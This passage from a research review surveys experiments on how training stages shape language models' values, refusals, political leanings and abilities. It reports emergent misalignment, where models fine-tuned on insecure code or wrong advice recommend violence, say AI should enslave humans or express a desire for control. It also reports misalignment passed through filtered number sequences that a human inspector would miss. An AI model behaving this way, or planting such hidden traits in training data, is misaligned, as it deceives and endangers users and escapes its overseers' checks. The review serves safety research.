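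| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI | Mid-training only | 67% | 45% |
| Badly behaved AI | Very end | 74% | 46% |

These rates are for the article questions, without a system prompt. Documents added late, though only about a tenth as many, had a larger effect on base models than documents spread throughout pre-training. After post-training, the model given late documents about bad AI was about 10 points worse than the ordinary model, whereas the model given many more such documents throughout pre-training was 8 points better. Half a billion tokens of good examples at the very end worked almost as well as 5.5 billion spread throughout, so a developer could add such text to an existing base model without repeating pre-training.

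The effect may be fairly narrow. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and models of this size can't do long tasks. The successful documents also closely resembled the test. When Tice and colleagues instead used stories about kind and loyal AI characters in mid-training, misaligned choices fell far less. On personality tests for traits such as narcissism, post-training removed most of the differences between the models. The published margins of error cover only changes in the wording of the prompts. Tice and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to repeat the pre-training, which took about 20,000 processor-hours per model.

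### The timing of safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied timing more systematically, but they focused on refusals rather than an AI's own goals. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Three schedules introduced safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. A fourth used only safe text throughout. The safety data consisted of harmful web documents rewritten to explain the danger, and requests followed by refusals, made from the worst of those documents. In one version of the experiment, a warning tag also marked harmful passages.

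Sam and colleagues tested each model as a base model, then after standard instruction tuning with some safety examples, and again after one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last step is the kind of benign fine-tuning a customer might do.

The best time to introduce safety data depended on how Sam and colleagues generated the answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that received safety data from 20% or 60% of the way through pre-training had the lowest harmful-compliance rates, both as base models and after instruction tuning. The base model that had seen only safe text had the highest. After the mathematics training, the model that started at 20% had the lowest rate. With SafeBeam, a method that writes several continuations in parallel and drops those that the model is most likely to follow with the warning tag, starting safety data at the beginning of pre-training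 worked best at all three stages.

Starting earlier also means more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. That is true for ordinary sampling, but under SafeBeam the model with the most safety data did best, so quantity could explain the SafeBeam result.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) removed this confound. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and had another model write short first-person comments reflecting those values on about 10% of the pre-training documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens. The researchers trained one model on the comments throughout pre-training and another on the same comments only at the end. All the models then received the same post-training.

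In the largest models, which had 3 billion weights and were pre-trained on 500 billion tokens, early comments were clearly better for values. On moral dilemmas not covered in training, the model with early comments chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. In a smaller pair, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

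This is hard to reconcile with the success of late documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment, which also used two-choice questions about AI misbehaviour. Model size can't fully explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues' models were larger. The kind of text may matter more. Tice and colleagues' documents described situations very like those in the test, and a model may need little time to learn such direct examples. Minder and colleagues' comments were reactions to ordinary web pages, and the model had to infer from those comments how an AI should act in a dilemma.

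Minder and colleagues also varied post-training, so their study comes closest to a full factorial experiment on these behaviours. They raised the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from zero to 60%. The scores on values hardly changed, and the models with early comments stayed ahead throughout. However, jailbreaks succeeded much less often once the data included any safety examples, and raising the share beyond 5% reduced their success little further. Across the settings they tested, pre-training accounted for most of the variation in values, and post-training had a large effect on refusals.

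Even the effect on values depended on both stages. In the main experiments, the post-training answers had the same voice and principles as the comments. When Minder and colleagues instead kept the original answers from the source datasets, the early comments improved results on the dilemmas far less. Pre-training could still supply knowledge that matching post-training left out. When they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with early comments still cited that article at 21% of its normal rate on average, while the ordinary model never cited it.

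### Fine-tuning that contradicts earlier training

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few post-training examples teach the opposite of what the added text taught. None of the post-training described so far did this deliberately. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crews. They mid-trained base models with up to 110 billion weights on documents about one kind of clerk, taught the models to follow instructions, and fine-tuned them on 8,192 example assignments.

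In the first version, the charter and the price led to the same choice in every example. Baines and colleagues then tested the largest model on cases where the two conflicted. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, followed by fine-tuning, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the documents were about profit instead, it chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time. The fine-tuning was identical, so the earlier documents had determined how the model generalised from it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports a similar result, in which two models with identical fine-tuning learned different values because the earlier documents explained the desired behaviour differently.

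Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite policy. The charter model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the profit model chose the cheapest crews in 46%. Across model sizes and amounts of mid-training, changing the fine-tuning examples generally had a larger effect than changing the quantity of documents.

The 164 examples overrode 190 million tokens, but no fine-tuning examples favoured the policy the model had already learned. The other 98% fitted either policy. When Baines and colleagues included equal numbers of examples for both policies (10% each), both of the learned preferences still weakened.

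The documents were also a poor substitute for examples. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The documents' effect also depended on the type of fine-tuning. In another model, they raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When a model did reason in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew.

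Most of these results come from one fictional task and a single seed per condition, and the final fine-tuning used LoRA. Results from AI companies are mixed. In the *Model Spec Midtraining* experiments, according to Anthropic's account, researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The documents reduced misaligned behaviour at every fine-tuning size, but they taught the same thing as the fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) addresses the question that Tice and colleagues raised. Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI found the effects tended to disappear as models learned to reason, with no clear benefit in more realistic tests. They also cite work at Anthropic in which the effects of documents about a constitution persisted through reinforcement learning.

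### Political leaning and stereotypes

Researchers have disagreed most openly about where a model's political leaning comes from. The usual view is that it comes from the pre-training corpus. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found pre-trained models in all four quadrants of the political compass, which has one axis for economic views and one for social views. It suggested that books had shaped many older models, while newer ones learned mainly from web text, which tends to be more liberal. It also mentioned human feedback as a possible cause in GPT-3 and later models. The models it compared differ in much more than their corpora, so the comparison can't show how much of their leaning comes from the corpus.

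*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias, finding that it appeared in post-training. The paper compares base and chat versions of seven open models, from seven laboratories in the United States, France and China, on multiple-choice questions in English, French and Chinese. The language of the prompt could amplify the bias.

That is good evidence that the released models were more biased than their base models, but weaker evidence that the corpus doesn't matter. A base model that handles multiple-choice questions badly may spread its answers over the options and look neutral whatever corpus it was trained on. In Itzhak and colleagues' belief-bias results, two base models both scored near zero but responded to fine-tuning in opposite ways. The two political studies also measure different things, since a model's answers on taxes or social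 questions don't necessarily predict which countries its answers favour.

A proper test would pre-train models on politically different corpora, give them the same post-training, and then vary the post-training too. OLMo 3 would be a good starting point because its data are public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) has begun to examine these data, and found that only a few per cent of nearly 474,000 documents from the pre-training corpus were political. But if 4% of documents are political and the political ones are of average length, they would account for 220 billion of the 5.5 trillion pre-training tokens, more than twice as many as OLMo 3's mid-training used.

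*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measures social stereotypes in successive saved copies of a small model, OLMo 2 1B. Between steps 200 and 1,000 of the stage that produced its Instruct version, none of the scores on CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, moved by more than three percentage points. Scores on general knowledge also hardly moved, so the stage may have changed the model very little overall. In that case, the stable CrowS-Pairs scores would be weak evidence about how firmly pre-training fixes stereotypes.

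### Training the finished models further

Releasing a model does not change its weights, so researchers can study a model that has completed post-training in place of a released one, and train it further to simulate a customer's fine-tuning. Several of these studies included this further training, and their results for values differed from their results for refusals.

Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. The researchers point out that elasticity would have predicted a return to the base models' levels. But this was a gentle test, because the new text was close to what the models had already been trained on. The multiple-choice questions came from their own mid-training and the programming examples from the Olmo 3 post-training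 data.

Minder and colleagues trained the models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, which did more damage. On one set of direct harmful requests, the harmful-compliance rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments in pre-training gave no clear protection. Scores on values also got worse in every model, but the models with early comments still scored better than the others. The researchers had to measure values slightly differently here because the training had left the models unable to answer reliably with a single letter. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought the harmful-compliance rate back to about 2% and largely restored the values.

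The difference also appeared without further training, when Minder and colleagues suppressed the direction in the models' activations associated with refusing. Refusals broke down in all the models, but those with early comments still scored best on values. This suggests that when someone fine-tunes a released model, a character acquired early may outlast the refusals, though the models tested were very small, at 3 billion weights.

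In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a released model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one on documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals and the other on questions with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%.

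The copy trained on documents had lost most of its advantage by the halfway point, but the two copies tied at the end because the weaker one improved by ten points without any more training on animals. The test evidently rewards skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The comparison was also uneven, since the copy trained on documents had received about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

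Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they added the documents after instruction tuning rather than before. That would make release an important boundary, since customers can only add documents after it. But they also saw a large loss after SFT when they started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the order of training can't be the full explanation. Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of synthetic text and updated all the weights, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens and LoRA. That difference in scale may matter more than whether the documents are added before or after release.

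Baines and colleagues' experiment bears most directly on testing before release. A customer's data could contain 164 examples that contradict what a developer taught in mid-training, even if the customer didn't intend it. The change would also be easy to miss. When Baines and colleagues talked to the two charter models, the one that now usually chose the cheapest crews could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as the one that followed it.

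## Experiments on how further fine-tuning changes values and character

A released model already has opinions and a character from earlier training when a customer fine-tunes it. To test how well these persist, researchers have trained a model to hold certain opinions, then tried to change them with further training. They have also found that fine-tuning on a few thousand narrow examples, such as answers containing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on subjects that don't appear in the examples.

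### Opinions after SFT and preference optimisation

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights, Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) with supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. Both stages correspond to a developer's post-training, so all their comparisons fall within that phase.

The researchers tested saved checkpoints on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic to measure the model's stance, then tracked how it changed. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

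Supervised fine-tuning changed models' stances early in training, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but these changes matched the leanings of the data. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

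Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, using three methods. One was DPO. Another, PPO, trains a separate model to score answers and penalises divergence from the SFT model. The third, SimPO, makes no comparison with the SFT model, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. With the UltraFeedback dataset, the supportive share changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

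| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The researchers call such changes minimal, which describes the DPO column better than the other two. SimPO's 27 points on climate change are more than the 15 that Alpaca added on immigration, although the topics differ.

They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model towards opposition but did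 not make it the model's main stance. PPO changed stances more when they weakened its penalty.

The finding that SFT sets a model's values therefore depends partly on the use of ordinary preference data. It still matters after release, because customers often fine-tune models with SFT, and in these experiments even data collected for other purposes changed a model's stance.

### Restoring a balance of opinion

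Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data directly. From American surveys they took multiple-choice questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, chose different answers. They then built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Their agreement score for a model is

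Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means balance.

Every training sequence began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

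On reworded versions of the training questions, all five sequences produced agreement scores further from 0.5 than the mixture in the training data, exaggerating its imbalance. On questions outside the training data, opinions moved in the same direction but less far. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture. Liu and colleagues also found the exaggeration when they started from released models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version of the experiment closest to a customer's fine-tuning.

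They next tested how hard it is to remove a preference. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on the eleven party mixtures, which gave the copies starting scores between 0.00 and 0.99, and then trained each copy again on every mixture. A second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% could bring all eleven to balance. After DPO, the models kept more of their starting preference. A balanced mixture left them close to where they began, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. In some sequences that included GRPO, some models did not reach balance on any mixture.

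This may be because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when a model gives the same answer every time, since all its attempts earn the same score. A thoroughly partisan model may never write the opposing answer, however strongly the new data favour it. The models trained with both DPO and GRPO kept the most of their starting preference, but this may be partly because their middle stage also used the starting mixture. They had two rounds of training on the old opinions before the last stage, which was meant to change them.

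A model's current score is also a poor guide to how easily more training can reverse it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models once more on the opposing group's answers and counted how many of their answers flipped. Among models that had been through three stages, those that had leaned Republican from the start flipped on 25% of questions, while those that had started Democratic and later turned Republican flipped on 62%. For models that ended up leaning Democratic, the corresponding figures were 28% and 83%. An earlier preference evidently has a lasting effect that testing the finished model doesn't reveal.

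A model can also pick up another model's opinions from answers that don't express them. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tests of common sense, general knowledge or mathematics, then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models, from three families, picked up some of the partisan leaning. A customer who fine-tunes on another model's answers could therefore import its opinions without any sign of them in the training data.

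### Narrow data with broad effects

Liu and colleagues mostly tested the opinions they had set out to teach. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one kind of flawed example causes harmful behaviour in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives a fuller account of experiments on released models and their derivatives.

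Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no mention of it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. They also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%, and in weaker models the effect was nearly absent.

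Control conditions help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar behaviour. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The flaws in the code alone therefore can't explain the change. The two insecure-code datasets differed in whether the answers implied an intention to deceive the user.

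The remaining control was a model fine-tuned to carry out harmful requests. It complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Losing refusals and becoming broadly misaligned are therefore different changes, and a test for one can miss the other.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original researchers had selected the eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. The format of the questions matters too. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the results without the instruction. The misalignment was strongest when they phrased the test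 questions like the training prompts.

Those sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences from a misaligned model can still cause misalignment after a filter removes such numbers. Someone inspecting the filtered data would probably notice nothing wrong.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas other than code, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did, while correct answers in the same areas caused none. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini.

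### Differences between models

Open models vary much more in emergent misalignment than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 of them, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, separately on secure and insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code behaved significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard with both random seeds, and three others met it with one. The effect increased with model size.

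Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight released models with derivatives fine-tuned on 13 datasets, using LoRA. They tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, the score is

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the rate of the bad behaviour. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. The table averages over the datasets:

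| Released model | All behaviours | Deception | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
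| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The scores in the deception column make the increase look larger than it is, because the released models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of these test items. Gemma 4's score of 0.425 therefore corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Ministral's high scores may partly reflect lost ability, since a model that knows less also gives more false answers.

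The two newest models changed least, but that doesn't show that newer models resist bad fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and LoRA didn't change the part that passes information between tokens in 48 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues suggest this may explain the near-zero result, and full fine-tuning might well give a different result. Each combination of model and dataset also had just one training run.

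These results show no clear relation to model size, but the largest model has only 70 billion weights, while Schreiber and Goldstein's two consistent cases both have more than 200 billion. The choice of data also matters. Averaged over Domingues and colleagues' eight models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although discrimination scores rose by 0.18. A customer who tested a derivative with only those questions would have missed the rise in discrimination.

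Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task by that checkpoint. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% after 8 of 40 steps. But Betley and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun, and concluded that early stopping was unlikely to be a solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned.

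The answer may depend on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein's criterion is also lenient, because a difference that isn't significant in 720 answers can still be real. Early stopping helps only customers who test for misalignment during training, and customers who don't know their data are flawed have little reason to test.

### The features involved and how to reverse the change

Wang and colleagues analysed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but on one model's activations. They trained it on activations from pre-training text, then ranked its 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on bad data. They tested the top 1,000 by adding or subtracting them while the model answered questions.

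Ten features had strong effects. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in pre-training text where morally questionable characters speak. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed misaligned answers. The feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were flawed, but misaligned answers appeared in tests only when the flawed share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code.

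Reversing the change took little training. Wang and colleagues continued training the insecure-code model on secure code, and about 120 examples cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead cut the score to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. Retraining on health advice also removed most of the broader misalignment but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did.

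Superficial features of the data may partly explain why the misalignment reverses so quickly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples undid the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers removed a surface difference from the data without changing its meaning, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. The paper argues that the effect is more fragile than earlier work implied and may partly reflect the choice of data and tests.

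Better pre-training has not prevented emergent misalignment so far. Tice and colleagues also tested whether pre-training on their documents about well-behaved AI would protect a model from it, and they report that it did not. Changing the fine-tuning data can work better. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment with GPT-4.1-mini in which rewriting the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour reduced misalignment from about 20% to about 3%, although targeted prompts could still bring out much of the misalignment.

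### Creating a character or selecting one

One explanation for all this is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and characters, and fine-tuning mainly changes which of them it imitates. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this view at length. On their account, developers' post-training picks out and refines a helpful assistant, and any further training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would write such an answer. In symbols, the idea is roughly

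P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(answers | requests, character)

Suppose that a careful programmer would leave an undisclosed flaw in 1% of answers, a careless one in 30% and a malicious one in 60%. With invented starting probabilities, the odds change quickly:

| Character | Before training | After one flawed answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 57% | 3% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 26% | 42% |
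| Malicious | 0.5% | 17% | 55% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might write it equally often, so the example wouldn't change the odds. That matches Betley and colleagues' control condition. But taken literally, the formula predicts that 6,000 examples would make the character nearly certain, while GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight questions only a fifth of the time. A malicious programmer needn't answer every question maliciously, but training clearly doesn't follow the formula exactly.

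A rival explanation is that bad fine-tuning simply wears away the developer's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein lean towards it because the models that started out best aligned got worse by the largest amounts. Those models also had the most room to fall. And safety training can't be essential, because Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had it. Betley and colleagues found the effect even in the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which became misaligned after insecure code but not after secure code. (They had to embed the questions in a programming task, which blurred the line between insecure code and misalignment.)

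The case for selection rests largely on signs that the relevant features exist before fine-tuning, such as Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, extracted from early checkpoints of an Olmo 3 base model, still changed the behaviour of the Instruct version after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It concludes that post-training only strengthens or weakens characters learned in pre-training. Wang and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning gives the model a single score for each answer, which is very little information for creating a malicious character, so the training perhaps drew on one the model had already learned.

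A sparse autoencoder that learned its features from pre-training text can't readily show a feature that only fine-tuning created, so the method was always likely to find old ones. Subtracting those features suppressed the misalignment, so they matter, but a model could still combine old features into a new character. The volume comparison also looks too simple. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how strongly 57 personal attributes in a prompt affected seven pairs of models at different stages of training. Training strengthened some effects and weakened others. In six of the seven pairs, separate adjustments for each attribute and task predicted the answers to new questions better than one overall adjustment.

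Post-training may also do more than select a character learned in pre-training. Minder and colleagues found that their pre-training comments had little visible effect on the base models, although they later made a large difference to values. At the end of pre-training, the model with comments scored 52.1% on their test of values and the ordinary one 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training in the same voice as the comments. Post-training may have selected a character that was already complete, or it may have assembled one from material that pre-training had supplied.

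The variety of bad behaviour is harder to explain as the selection of a single bad character learned in pre-training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models fine-tuned on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those fine-tuned on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of derivatives with identical rates on the original eight questions, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Selection could still explain this if pre-training supplies many bad characters, but the theory rules out fewer results as it allows more characters. The filtered number sequences are also difficult for the theory because they give a human reader no obvious clue about who wrote them.

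Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely their model explains an assistant's behaviour, including whether anything besides the assistant character could be pursuing its own goals. A stricter test of selection would be to predict, before any fine-tuning, how a particular dataset will change a model. Zhang and colleagues took a step towards this by using a model's activations on the test questions alone to predict how well aligned its answers to each question would be after narrow fine-tuning. This worked with activations from either the instruct model or the pre-trained model. Which questions get misaligned answers therefore depends partly on something present before post-training, though it need not be a whole character.

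## Experiments on what later training adds to knowledge and skill

If fine-tuning mostly brings out characters that a model learned to imitate in pre-training, it may do the same with knowledge and skill. Many researchers think it does. If they are right, a customer who fine-tunes a released model can make its abilities easier to use but can't add many new ones. A developer who searches thoroughly for hidden abilities before release would then find most of what fine-tuned versions will be able to do.

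### The superficial-alignment claim

*LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) popularised the hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. The researchers fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts with answers, without preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the fine-tuned model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

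A thousand examples can't contain most of what such a model can discuss, so that knowledge must come from pre-training. But the result shows only that a little fine-tuning is enough to make a good assistant. A much longer run, or a different kind of training, might still add a lot.

Jain and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning removes old abilities from small models trained on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. They fine-tuned a model to count a different letter, after which it no longer gave the old count. When they pruned the fine-tuned model by deleting a small part of the network, the old behaviour often came back. This suggests that fine-tuning had not overwritten the ability, since deleting connections could hardly recreate it. They also probed the model by training a simple classifier on its hidden states, and the classifier could often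 work out the old answer even though the model no longer gave it.

Probing is the weaker evidence, since hidden states can contain information that the model doesn't use. But the old ability also returned after further training on only a few examples of a related task. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. These results are better evidence about what survives fine-tuning than about what it can add, because a model can keep an old skill intact while learning an entirely new one.

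### Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned copies of the base model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pre-training and tested them on 18 datasets. They also tested each copy before fine-tuning, with a few worked examples in the prompt. In these tests before fine-tuning, the datasets fell into two groups. On some, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, scores rose early in pre-training and then levelled off. On others, such as MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, scores never improved.

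Fine-tuning produced large gains on tasks like MNLI but none on tasks like HellaSwag. Copies of the model saved later in pre-training did better on MNLI after fine-tuning than earlier copies, though all had scored equally badly before it. Pre-training had evidently taught the model something useful for MNLI that didn't show up in the prompted tests.

This fits the view that fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a model with more pre-training learns any new task better. The comparison between the two groups is also uneven, because the model trained on 6,000 examples from MNLI itself but only on general instruction data before the HellaSwag test.

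### Pass@k

Reinforcement learning is a stricter test of whether later training adds anything new. The answers used in supervised fine-tuning can contain something new to the model, but in the usual reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, the model learns only from its own attempts. It might learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might just become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

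To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In this invented example, a test has one easy problem and one hard one. The base model solves the easy problem in 10% of attempts and the hard one in 1%. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90% on the easy problem but lowers it to zero on the hard one.

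| Attempts | Base: easy | Base: hard | Base: average | Trained: easy | Trained: hard | Trained: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 37% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks eight times as good. With 100, the base model is well ahead.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised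 the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

A lucky guess also counts as a success, and becomes more likely with more attempts. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 very hard school problems that the base model had solved, at least one solution was sound. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because each answer had to pass a series of tests. The evidence that the base models already contained the trained models' lines of reasoning is weaker, because it rests partly on a comparison of 16 answers per model to two problems.

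For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained directly from them. For programming and image tasks, they started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, so those results apply more directly to fine-tuning after release.

The same work also contains an exception to the superficial-alignment claim. A 7-billion-weight model trained on long worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. So later training can extend what a model can do if it uses another model's reasoning, and customers can do this kind of fine-tuning too.

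### Problems that the starting model never solves

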